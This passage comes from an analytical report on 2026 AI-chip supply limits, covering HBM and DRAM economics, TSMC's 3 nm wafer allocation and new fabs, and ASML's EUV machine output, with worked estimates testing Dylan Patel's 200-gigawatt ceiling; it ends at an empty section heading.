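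However, memory makers don't automatically gain by switching to HBM. Because HBM uses three to four times the wafer area per bit, a gigabyte of it has to sell for $36 to $48 to bring in as much per wafer as DDR5 at $12, not counting the cost of stacking. SK Hynix says its HBM prices for 2027 will narrow the gap with ordinary DRAM, which suggests HBM had fallen behind while DDR5 prices rose sharply.

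### Could AI run on ordinary DRAM?

If AI chips could use ordinary DRAM, each wafer would supply three to four times as many bits. Patel's interviewer suggested using it for AI agents that work unattended for hours, since nobody is watching each word appear.

A chip with DDR5 would suit some work, such as labelling or translating short texts. Suppose it runs the same model, can calculate fast enough to write 50,000 tokens a second, and handles 5,000 short requests at once. Each request has a cache of only 0.02 GB, and the chip reads 200 GB in total per step. The calculations take 100 milliseconds. With HBM4 the reading takes 10 milliseconds, so memory isn't the limit and the chip writes its full 50,000 tokens a second. With DDR5 the reading takes 200 milliseconds and the chip writes 25,000 tokens a second, which is half the output with HBM4, compared with a twentieth for long documents. Each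 request would then advance at five tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads, which is fast enough to process millions of short texts overnight.

Agents that write software are a poor fit for DDR5 because they keep long files and histories in their caches. Their users are also the customers who pay the most, and Patel objects that these customers don't want slow models anyway. He estimates that Anthropic could already offer its Opus model at a quarter or a fifth of the price, on its existing HBM chips, if it ran at about half the speed. He says it doesn't because a job that takes hours would then take a day. This is a strong argument against designing a new accelerator around DDR5, which would have to beat that discount. It is weaker as a prediction of what customers will accept, because he made it in March 2026 and a large enough price gap could change their minds.

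Chips with HBM can also move some data to cheaper memory. For example, while an agent waits for another program to finish, the system can store its cache there and fetch it later. SK Hynix is expanding sales of low-power DRAM modules for AI servers and developing a faster form of flash. These measures save wafers, but ordinary DRAM is sold out too, so AI servers still compete with phones and PCs for memory.

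### Will the shortage last?

Memory has a long history of shortages that end in gluts. Prices rise, every maker builds at once, the new fabs open about two years later, and prices collapse. SK Hynix went from its 1.8 trillion won loss in late 2023 to a profit of 7 trillion won a year later and 83 trillion two years after that. Profits that high give every maker a reason to build, and most of the projects in the table will start producing in 2027 and 2028.

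The shortage shows some early signs of easing. By October 2026 memory prices were rising more slowly, partly because phone and PC makers were buying less. Acer's chief executive expects PC prices to fall by late 2027 as Chinese memory reaches the market and consumers refuse to pay more.

The makers all expect the shortage to last for years, but they disagree about how long. Samsung expects the market to stay tight through 2028. SK Hynix, which a year earlier had forecast an HBM shortage through 2027, now expects a shortage through 2030. Micron says it cannot see when the market will balance and expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026.

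All three benefit when investors believe this, so their forecasts are weak evidence. SK Hynix's shares rose almost 11 percent on the day of its forecast. Samsung's fell as much as 6 percent the next morning, and analysts attributed the drop partly to its less optimistic outlook.

The contracts are better evidence because customers have put money behind them. The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* reports that the deposits SK Hynix collects are meant to hold customers to their orders, which should discourage double ordering. A customer that has put down about a fifth still has a reason to walk away if the price falls far enough, and a bankrupt customer can't pay the rest. But even the minimum prices in Micron's contracts would give it a higher gross margin than it earned at the peak of any earlier cycle, so a glut would hurt it less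 than the last one did.

Memory makers are also building more cautiously than in earlier booms. SK Hynix is starting its fabs earlier but will install equipment in stages, as customers' demand and finances allow. Most of Micron's extra spending in 2027 is for construction, so that more factory space is ready from late 2028. Once the buildings are finished, the makers can add output faster than they can now, if they can get enough EUV machines.

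## The shortage of leading-edge wafers

Logic wafers were plentiful during the packaging shortage of 2023, but by 2026 they were among the scarcest inputs, especially at 3 nm, the process that most new AI chips use. TSMC found some extra wafers by favouring AI customers over phone makers and converting older lines, but the first of its new 3 nm fabs won't start volume production until 2027.

### Why 3 nm ran short

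TSMC's 3 nm process began earning revenue in 2023, mostly from phones and PCs. Apple used it for iPhone and Mac processors, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel used it too. AI accelerators mainly stayed on variants of the 5 nm process, so they didn't compete for the same production lines.

SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes how nearly every family of accelerators then moved to 3 nm. Google moved first, with a TPU that was already in production in 2025, and planned a huge increase in volume for 2026. Amazon's Trainium3 entered production early in 2026, and Nvidia was switching from Blackwell, a 5 nm-class chip, to Rubin. AMD was already at 3 nm, and Meta was following in smaller volumes. Other chips in AI servers also moved to 3 nm, including the CPUs in Rubin systems and the switches that connect their GPUs.

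TSMC makes most of the world's advanced wafers, so its past spending largely determined their supply. On *TSMC's Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company gave its capital spending for 2024 and 2025, along with three-year and five-year totals that imply the earlier figures in the table.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $33 billion a year on average |
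| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion |

TSMC invested less in the two years after ChatGPT came out than in the two years before, and Chiam and colleagues note that its spending passed the old peak only in 2025. A fab takes two to three years to build and then has to ramp up production, so TSMC's spending from about 2022 to 2024 paid for most of its 2026 capacity.

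The caution was understandable in 2023, when TSMC had idle 5 nm lines. Even in January 2026, when an analyst asked whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous about it", because a careless investment of more than $50 billion would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent the previous months questioning cloud companies about their AI business and checking their finances.

### TSMC's statements in 2026

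In that January call, Wei said the cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve it before worrying about anything else. They had started arranging their electricity five or six years earlier. In June he told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time...'*). In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wei said the gap between demand and supply was "so big" and that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he couldn't rule out a dip before then.

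On 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth fab in Arizona, Wei told his customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." AMD's Lisa Su, who followed him on stage, said she couldn't leave without asking for more, as Mint reported. Wei was joking, and chief executives have reasons to advertise demand, so the remark alone is weak evidence of a shortage. TSMC's capital budget and growth forecast are better evidence. The budget has doubled since 2024, and the forecast for 2026 revenue growth rose from close to 30 percent in January to 44 percent in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

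Prices have played a smaller part in this shortage than in the memory shortage. In June, Wei promised shareholders to keep prices stable, and in July he said customers couldn't survive fourfold or fivefold price rises. TSMC doesn't sell wafers to the highest bidder, so it has to decide who gets them.

It is harder to tell whether wafers or packaging limited AI chips more in 2026. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that wafers had become the dominant bottleneck and packaging was easing, but Wei still described packaging as very tight in July. Both can be true, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its 3 nm output, according to Chiam and colleagues. If the plan works, both kinds of production line are full at the same time, and a customer who orders late can't get wafers or packaging.

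### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

TSMC gives AI customers clear priority at 3 nm. Their dies are larger and need more complex packaging, so each brings in more money, and Patel says TSMC also earns higher margins on them than on phone chips. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, counting accelerators, the processors that work alongside them and networking chips.

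Some of that shift comes from phone makers moving to newer technology. Apple and others already planned to move their best phone chips to 2 nm, and the 3 nm shortage is speeding up the move. TSMC's revenue is consistent with this. Phones' share of it fell from 29 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). But total revenue grew so much that phone revenue still rose, from an average of about $8.8 billion a quarter to $9.8 billion. The 2 nm process, which started volume production at the end of 2025, already brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue. Because 2 nm wafers are more expensive, the number of phone wafers may have fallen even as phone revenue rose, but phone makers have clearly not left TSMC's leading-edge lines.

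A weak phone market could free more 3 nm capacity for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate phone makers' 3 nm orders for 2026 at 437,000 wafers. Moving 5 percent of these to AI would be enough for about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPUv7. Moving 25 percent, which they call a more extreme scenario, would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers of 3 nm for each gigawatt of Rubin chips, a quarter of the phone wafers would supply

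$$\frac{0.25 \times 437{,}000}{55{,}000} \approx 2\ \text{gigawatts}.$$

Phone makers' orders assumed slight growth, but SemiAnalysis already saw signs of a fall of a little over 10 percent, which would free enough leading-edge wafers for about one gigawatt of AI chips. Those chips would also need DRAM, which is in short supply too. By Patel's figures, two gigawatts of Rubin take about 340,000 DRAM wafers.

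### How much capacity is left to move

Two estimates seem to disagree about how much more wafer capacity could be shifted to AI chips. Epoch AI found that AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so their supply could have grown eightfold before they used every wafer. Yet in March 2026 Patel said that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs.

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods and processes. Epoch AI's figure is for wafers made before most AI chips moved to 3 nm, and it covers everything from 3 to 5 nm, which includes many phone and PC chips. Its AI share also excludes server processors, networking chips and smaller chip designers such as Meta.

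TSMC's accounts suggest that AI's share was somewhat higher over all of 2025. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its $122 billion revenue, or about $22 billion. Advanced packaging brought in a little over 10 percent. Even if all of the packaging revenue came from accelerators, nearly $10 billion of accelerator revenue would still have come from wafers, about 15 percent of TSMC's combined revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm.

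A rough estimate for 2026 has to combine the two processes. TSMC earned about the same from 3 nm as from 5 nm in the second and third quarters, so each gets a weight of one half. SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of 3 nm at just under 60 percent. For 5 nm, Epoch AI's 12 percent gives a starting point, because nearly all of the AI chips it counted were on that process. In 2025 the 5 nm process earned 60 percent of the combined revenue of 3 nm and 5 nm, so AI's share of 5 nm alone was about $0.12 / 0.6 = 20$ percent. If it has not changed, AI's share of the two processes together is

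$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 40\ \text{percent}.$$

This calculation uses revenue as a stand-in for wafers and mixes two definitions of an AI chip, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. The result is probably too low, because Nvidia was still shipping more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, and Blackwells are made on the 5 nm lines.

The last column of the table shows how far AI's supply could grow if AI took every remaining wafer and total output stayed the same.

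| Estimate | Wafers counted | AI's share | Maximum growth from reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, late 2024 to mid-2025 | 3–5 nm, worldwide | 12% | 8× |
| Rough estimate for 2026 | 3 nm and 5 nm, TSMC | about 40% | 2.5× |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 3 nm, TSMC | just under 60% | 1.7× |
| SemiAnalysis, 2027 | 3 nm, TSMC | 86% | 1.2× |

Sales of compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If chips get 1.6 times faster each year, the number of chips has to grow about 1.6-fold a year to sustain that. Giving AI every 3 nm wafer in 2026 would cover roughly one year of growth and leave no 3 nm wafers for phones and PCs. So Patel overstated the case for 2026, but he will be about right in 2027. His own firm still counted 437,000 3 nm wafers for phones in 2026.

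The 5 nm lines have more spare capacity, but a designer can't move a 3 nm chip there without redesigning it. Nvidia could keep making Blackwells on them for longer, if it can find the memory and packaging. The 2 nm process may also allow a second round of reallocation from phones to AI chips. Phones have taken most of its early output, but AI chips are starting to use it, beginning with the compute dies of AMD's MI400.

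### Getting more from existing lines

TSMC converts 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, and its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines can take over some steps for one another when they have spare time. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push 3 nm output above the lines' rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Wei says using AI in its fabs has raised TSMC's productivity by 1 or 2 percent at almost no cost to the company.

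These gains are quick because they don't need a new building, but they are limited. The conversions also take capacity from 5 nm lines that still make Blackwells, so lower output of other AI chips offsets part of each gain at 3 nm.

### Ordering early

Early orders determine who gets wafers, though they don't immediately increase the supply. In the March interview, Patel's interviewer cited SemiAnalysis figures that put Nvidia's share of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027 at more than 70 percent. Patel attributes this to Nvidia committing earlier than Google and Amazon. Both rivals had setbacks, and one of their chips was delayed by a couple of quarters.

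Google's demand then rose faster than TSMC had planned for. By Patel's account, Google's orders for TPU capacity increased several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Anthropic had agreed to buy about a million TPUs. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Use of Google's own AI products grew quickly a few months later, and by then TSMC had sold nearly all its 2026 capacity. Patel says Google now fills many of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs made.

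Patel says TSMC is also happier to give Amazon wafers for Graviton, a CPU, than for Trainium, an AI chip, because it expects demand for CPUs to be more stable.

Firm orders can increase total supply if they persuade TSMC to build more. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore builds for less than the total, and it checks the progress of customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. This protects it against the double counting that Altman described, but capacity arrives late when the demand turns out to be real. TSMC has less reason to doubt a non-cancellable order than a forecast, so firm orders should do more to persuade it to build a fab.

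### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only companies besides TSMC that make chips at the leading edge. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is splitting its AI5 and AI6 chips between Samsung and TSMC, and that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Patel says Apple is also talking to other manufacturers because AI customers are squeezing it out of TSMC. The US government backs Intel, which gives American companies a political reason to use it.

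Moving a chip to another foundry takes years, because each foundry's process has its own design rules. Wei said in January that a designer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and that production then takes another one to two years to ramp. Wei benefits if customers believe this, but Intel's slow progress in packaging, which is simpler than making wafers, supports his claim.

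The two companies are also too small to relieve the shortage soon. If TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced wafers, doubling every other maker's output would raise the world's supply by only about 10 percent.

### New fabs

A large increase in 3 nm output requires new clean rooms, the sealed halls where chipmakers process wafers. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a clean room filters its air constantly. It also needs large supplies of very pure water, gases and chemicals, as well as foundations that absorb vibration. Most of this must be in place before anyone can install the machines. The chipmaker then tests them and runs trial wafers until enough of the chips work. Because each stage depends on the one before, extra money shortens the process only a little.

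TSMC's second fab in Arizona is expected to take almost five years to go from announcement to volume production. In December 2022, TSMC announced that construction had started and that 3 nm production would begin in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The company finished the building by January 2026, planned to install equipment that year, and now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Permits are one reason that work is slower in the United States than in Taiwan.

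The table gives the dates for 3 nm from TSMC's October 2026 call, according to Taiwanese press coverage.

| New 3 nm fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

In July TSMC listed only one new 3 nm fab in Taiwan, so it must have decided on the additional one between July and October, at most 20 months before production. That is too little time to build a fab from scratch, so TSMC probably had a building under way that it could assign to 3 nm, which would be another form of reallocation. Even so, fabs need a year or more to reach full output, so only the first Tainan fab is likely to add many wafers before 2028. Chiam and colleagues likewise wrote in March 2026 that TSMC couldn't add enough capacity to meet demand for two years.

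TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and it is building about 20 fabs worldwide, including 13 for leading-edge chips and packaging in Taiwan. Goldman Sachs forecasts TSMC's 2027 capital spending at $85 billion and UBS forecasts $90 billion, according to a Chinese report on the October call. TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas and is in talks with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project. Wei says TSMC would have to run any shared plant itself.

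TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to its own page about the project, but accounts of the December ceremony differ on the amount. Mint's article gives both $165 billion and $265 billion, while President Trump said $365 billion. Wei spoke on stage of "another 100 billion", but according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*, a company spokesperson said the total had not increased since July, when TSMC first announced that sum. The U.S. Department of Commerce had also used the $265 billion figure, in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

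Little of that money will produce wafers soon. In July, Wei declined to give a schedule for the extra $100 billion, saying it depended on the market and customers' needs. TSMC says it is speeding up its work in Arizona, but if the fifth fab takes as long as the second, it will start production in 2031.

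## How many AI chips the world's EUV machines can make

TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can't equip their new fabs without EUV lithography machines, which only ASML builds. In March 2026 Patel estimated that the world's EUV machines could make at most about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year by 2030, if they made nothing else. ASML has since planned to build more machines than he expected, but it has admitted that they won't be enough.

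### Inside an EUV machine

Almost all materials absorb EUV light, including air and the glass in DUV machines' lenses. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers its light with mirrors. ASML developed the mirrors with the German optics firm Zeiss, and they have more than 100 layers, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. A single surface reflects almost no EUV light, but the layers are spaced so that their weak reflections reinforce one another.

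The machine makes its light from tiny droplets of tin. A generator releases them into a vessel, where, by Patel's account, a laser hits each droplet three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third, far stronger, heats it until it gives off light at 13.5 nm. A collector mirror gathers this light and sends it into the rest of the machine (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023, *EUV Industrialization*, ASML conference slides). The source in the 2010 prototype produced one watt, which was enough for experiments but not for a factory. Current sources produce about 500 watts, and ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts in early 2026.

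Very little of this light reaches the wafer. ASML rates its machines at a dose (the energy the resist receives) of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, or about 21 joules over a whole wafer. A 500-watt source emits that much in 0.04 seconds, but a machine rated at 220 wafers an hour spends 16 seconds on each one. Even if the light is on for only a third of that time, less than 1 percent of it reaches the wafer.

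To print a field, the largest area the machine can expose at once (26 by 33 mm), a platform called the mask stage carries the mask through the light while the wafer stage carries the wafer the opposite way. Because the optics shrink the image fourfold, the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer, and Patel puts its acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. At 220 wafers an hour and 96 fields per wafer, the machine has less than 0.2 seconds per field, including the move to the next one. It also has to align each layer precisely with the last. For the current model, the NXE:3800E, ASML's specification allows a mismatch of 0.9 nm between layers printed on different machines.

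### Why ASML can't quickly build more

Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, makes the EUV machine's light source in San Diego. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML assembles and tests the machine near Eindhoven, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planes, and reassembles and retests it there. Patel says this takes many months.

Zeiss's mirrors are probably the hardest part to make in larger numbers. Patel thinks each machine has 18 of them, so building 65 machines a year takes about 1,200 mirrors, too few for mass production. He calls the work "artisanal" and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it. In 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that to supply more lenses Zeiss would have to get permits, build clean rooms, order equipment and hire people before it could start on a lens, which takes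 more than 12 months to make. The Irish Times reprinted his Financial Times interview as *Chip makers face two-year shortage of critical equipment*. ASML then had about 700 suppliers of product parts and regarded 200 of them as critical.

Decisions about optics also commit ASML for years. The NXE:3600D, the model before the current one, uses its own version of the Zeiss optics. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that the company would use up its last sets of those optics that year, according to Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). An analyst had asked about the model because demand for 3 nm chips was lasting longer than expected.

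Extra money would do little to speed this up. Patel estimates that the EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs $50 billion. The machines make another gigawatt every year, so over ten years they add about $120 million to the cost of each, or a quarter of 1 percent. Press reports put the price of a standard EUV machine nearer $200 million than Patel's $300 to $400 million, which would make the share even smaller. AI companies could easily pay several times as much, but that wouldn't train mirror polishers any faster. It would mainly help the companies outbid other chip buyers.

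ASML also has a reason not to build too much. It sells to a cyclical industry, and a factory it finishes in 2029 could open in a slump. Nick Rossolillo, whose firm owns ASML shares, told NDTV Profit that "staying capacity constrained protects the business" in the weak years he expects after customers finish their new plants. That is his view and not ASML's policy, but a company without competitors does have that incentive.

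### Patel's estimate

Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, the 3 nm wafers take 1.1 million exposures. He put the total for all three kinds of wafer at roughly 2 million.

He didn't break down the other 900,000 exposures, but they must be mostly for memory. Even if each 5 nm wafer needed 20 exposures, those wafers would account for only 120,000. The rest comes to about five exposures per DRAM wafer. So around 40 percent of the EUV exposures for an AI chip are for its memory, and memory makers and TSMC are competing for the same machines. In the second quarter of 2026, 51 percent of ASML's sales of new machines went to logic makers and 49 percent to memory makers.

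Next, Patel assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. The number of machines for one gigawatt a year is then

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 24 \times 365 \times 0.9} \approx 3.4,$$

which he rounded to three and a half. He counted 250 to 300 machines already in use and expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That makes about 700 by the end of the decade, and 700 divided by 3.5 is 200 gigawatts a year.

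This is far more than the industry makes today, and Patel presented it as evidence that OpenAI's ambition is feasible. Altman wants a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year, about a quarter of the total. But Musk has talked of 100 gigawatts a year in space, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these four would want around 250 gigawatts a year, leaving nothing for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, China or phones.

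### How many wafers a machine really prints

The weakest number in the calculation is the 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates the NXE:3600D at 160 and the NXE:3800E at 220, and in April ASML (2026) announced an upgrade that raises the NXE:3800E to 230. At 230 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, a gigawatt of chips would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could make chips for about 635 gigawatts a year, about three times Patel's ceiling.

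Part of the gap comes from the dose of light. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and chance differences in where they land can spoil a fine pattern. Chipmakers can reduce these errors with a higher dose, but the machine must then expose each field for longer. ASML rated an earlier model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour for a dose of 20 millijoules and 135 for a dose of 30, or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds a wafer. Each extra 10 millijoules therefore adds about 5.5 seconds, and about 10 seconds go on work that doesn't depend on the dose, such as loading the wafer and moving between fields. If the same relationship held at higher doses, that machine would slow to 75 wafers an hour at a dose of about 69 millijoules.

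A higher dose is a less convincing explanation for low throughput on newer machines. To slow the NXE:3800E from 230 wafers an hour to 75, the dose would have to rise from 30 to 92 mJ/cm², even if the machine spent all its time exposing wafers and none moving them.

Throughput also depends on the layout of the fields. The ratings assume 96 fields of 26 by 33 mm, the layout that ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* gives for an earlier model. Many chips don't fill a field that size. If a die measured 26 by 20 mm, only one would fit in each field, and the machine would have to print about 160 smaller fields per wafer. The total exposure time would hardly change, since the area is the same, but the wafer would stop and turn round more often. For AI chips the loss of throughput should be small, because their logic dies nearly fill the field.

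The rest of the gap is probably time when the machine works but has no production wafer to print, and ASML's data on machines in the field suggest that there is a lot of it. A chart by Maas and colleagues shows that customers had exposed 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022, counting each pass through a machine separately. ASML had shipped 127 machines by the end of 2021 and 181 by the end of 2022. The average machine therefore exposed about 925 wafers a day in 2022, whereas Patel's assumption implies 1,620. The average is somewhat too low for production machines, because new machines take months to install and some serve only research. The 51 busiest machines each exposed more than half a million wafers that year, or at least 1,370 a day. The record for a whole week, on an NXE:3600D, was over 2,900 a day.

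The table applies these rates to Patel's 700 machines.

| Output of each machine | Wafers exposed per day | Machines per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year, all for AI | Gigawatts a year, half for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet average in 2022 | 925 | 5.9 | 118 | 59 |
| Minimum for the 51 busiest in 2022 | 1,370 | 4.0 | 175 | 88 |
| Patel's assumption | 1,620 | 3.4 | 207 | 103 |
| Best week by 2022 | 2,900 | 1.9 | 370 | 185 |
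| NXE:3600D at its rated speed, 90% uptime | 3,456 | 1.6 | 442 | 221 |
| NXE:3800E at its rated speed, 90% uptime | 4,968 | 1.1 | 635 | 317 |

Patel's figure is therefore a reasonable guess at what a large fleet does in practice, and well below what the machines could do in principle. A shortage gives chipmakers a reason to work their machines harder, which could raise the ceiling above 200 gigawatts.

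AI's share of the machines matters as much as their speed. Patel assumed for simplicity that AI would get every machine, but said this won't happen. If phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers used half the exposures, the ceiling would fall to about 100 gigawatts, and Altman's gigawatt a week would take half of the world's AI chips.

### ASML's plans since March

ASML raised its forecasts for standard, or "low-NA", EUV machines during 2026. (It also sells a few "high-NA" machines, which print finer detail and cost about $400 million each.) In April the company planned at least 60 standard machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027, the number Patel had used. In July ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65 and planned 30 percent more for 2027, or about 85. It also began studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 that year.

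Patel said in March that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, the company was considering making more than that number a year, two years sooner. His account of why the machines are hard to build may well be right, but it led him to underestimate how many ASML could make in its existing factories.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that even 110 EUV machines a year would fit into the company's existing clean rooms. To make them fit, ASML is cutting the time between starting a machine and shipping it (Jacob 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*). If the number of assembly bays sets the limit, going from 65 machines a year to 110 means each machine has to spend about 40 percent less time in its bay. ASML could also give EUV machines more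 floor space, but that would be awkward because it also wants to build 30 percent more of its most advanced DUV machines each year.

In April Fouquet promised to keep ASML from becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In July, when an analyst asked whether supply would match demand, he said yes, though demand was still changing. By 14 October he no longer expected supply to match demand. In *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's results video, he says that growth of 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028 "will not allow us to meet our customer demand". By then customers were asking to order for 2029 and even 2030.

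ASML is now looking for ways to build perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028. It has started building a second campus in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't be ready until 2029 and will take time to start producing machines, so until then any extra output has to come from its current factories. Fouquet also told investors that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not the limit. ASML knows its suppliers far better than Patel does, though it also has reason to reassure its shareholders. If Fouquet is right, ASML is limited by its own assembly space and staff, and the Eindhoven campus should eventually help.

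Customers seem serious about their orders. ASML now asks for down payments that Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030, partly so that early customers can't take every machine before others have made their plans. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) cites industry officials in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are planning several large fabs, who said a bottleneck could appear if demand stays strong beyond 2030. That is a milder warning than ASML's. The same article gives lead times of 18 months to two years for chipmaking equipment, so machines arriving now were mostly ordered around 2025.

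Patel's count of the existing fleet also looks slightly low. ASML had shipped 181 machines by the end of 2022, not counting its earliest models. Fouquet says 65 in 2026 is an increase of more than 50 percent, so ASML can't have shipped more than 43 in 2025. If it shipped 40 to 55 in each of 2023 and 2024, the total at the end of 2025 was roughly 300 to 335. The table starts from 320. ASML has given no figures for 2029 and 2030, so the low case keeps output at 110 a year, while the high case starts from 122 in 2028 and grows 30 percent a year.

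| Year | New machines, Patel (March 2026) | New machines, ASML's plans | Fleet at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 65 | 385 |
| 2027 | 80 | 85 | 470 |
| 2028 | not given | 110–122 | 580–590 |
| 2029 | not given | 110–159 (assumed) | 690–750 |
| 2030 | just over 100 | 110–206 (assumed) | 800–960 |

By this count the world will have 100 to 260 more machines at the end of 2030 than Patel expected. This raises his ceiling by less than it seems to, because he treated machines delivered in 2030 as if they worked all year. A machine shipped in the autumn makes almost nothing by December. Counting only the 690 to 750 machines delivered by the end of 2029 gives 205 to 220 gigawatts in 2030 at his rate of output, which is close to his own answer.

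Patel also chose to ignore improvements in each machine's speed. ASML will start shipping a model rated at 260 wafers an hour in 2027, with full volume in 2028, and expects to reach at least 330 early in the next decade. Dassen says the 2027 machines will be faster than the 2026 ones, so 30 percent more machines will mean about 45 percent more wafer capacity. If the 2025 fleet has an average rating of 150 wafers an hour, and new machines average 210 in 2026, 235 in 2027 and 260 after that, the fleet's average rating would be about 200 by the end of 2029.

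Patel's 75 wafers an hour looks more reasonable against that rating. His 1,620 wafers a day is about a third of what a machine rated at 200 an hour could expose running nonstop. In 2022 the busiest third of machines reached at least 36 percent on the same measure, so his estimate for 2030 roughly assumes that the whole fleet will be used as heavily as that third was. Chipmakers desperate for output could probably do better, and 300 gigawatts looks possible if all the capacity went to AI. Upgrades to existing machines and more efficient use of each exposure could raise that figure.

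### The shortage ASML predicted in 2022

ASML has warned of a shortage of its machines before. In March 2022 Wennink told the Financial Times, "Next year and the year after there will be shortages", and said ASML had to raise capacity by significantly more than 50 percent. *ASML says chip makers face a two year shortage of key machinery* (DutchNews, 2022) reported his warning the same day. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the shortage was already constraining his expansion plans and that Intel had sent manufacturing experts to help ASML.

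The shortage at the time covered older DUV machines as well as EUV. In April ASML said it could deliver only 60 percent of the DUV machines that customers wanted that year, according to Svět hardware's Czech report *ASML dokáže letos splnit jen 60 procent objednávek na DUV*. Customers had more than 500 on order, ASML expected to build about 240, and a new buyer faced a wait of at least two years. ASML told analysts that it was running at maximum capacity and expected demand to exceed supply well into 2023, according to eeNews Europe's *Lithography equipment in short supply through 2023 says ASML* (2022).

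ASML responded by announcing in November 2022 that it would be able to build 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. By then demand was already weakening. Just after the announcement, SemiAnalysis wrote in *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* that it saw a massive drop in how fully chipmakers were using their fabs. It predicted that the shortage of lithography machines would end in 2023 and doubted that customers would want 90 EUV machines a year.

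Customers exposed about 13 million wafers on EUV machines in the first quarter of 2023, the same as in an average quarter of 2022, although they had about a fifth more machines. The average machine therefore exposed about 16 percent fewer wafers. In 2025, ASML shipped fewer than half of the 90 EUV machines it had planned to be able to build.

The shortage thus ended mainly because customers stopped needing the machines, and the extra capacity arrived later. According to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, ASML designed the expansion as capacity it could activate when needed, and was activating it in spring 2026. This probably explains how the company could plan for 110 machines without a new building. ASML therefore entered the current shortage with spare capacity, which it will have used up by 2028.

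The 2022 episode is a good reason to doubt forecasts for 2029 and 2030, when a fall in AI spending could again leave ASML with orders to cancel and too much factory space. It is a weaker reason to doubt the shortage in 2027, because ASML had nearly filled its 2027 production with orders by July 2026, and customers who have paid deposits are less likely to drop out than those who just joined a queue.

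### AI's share of the exposures

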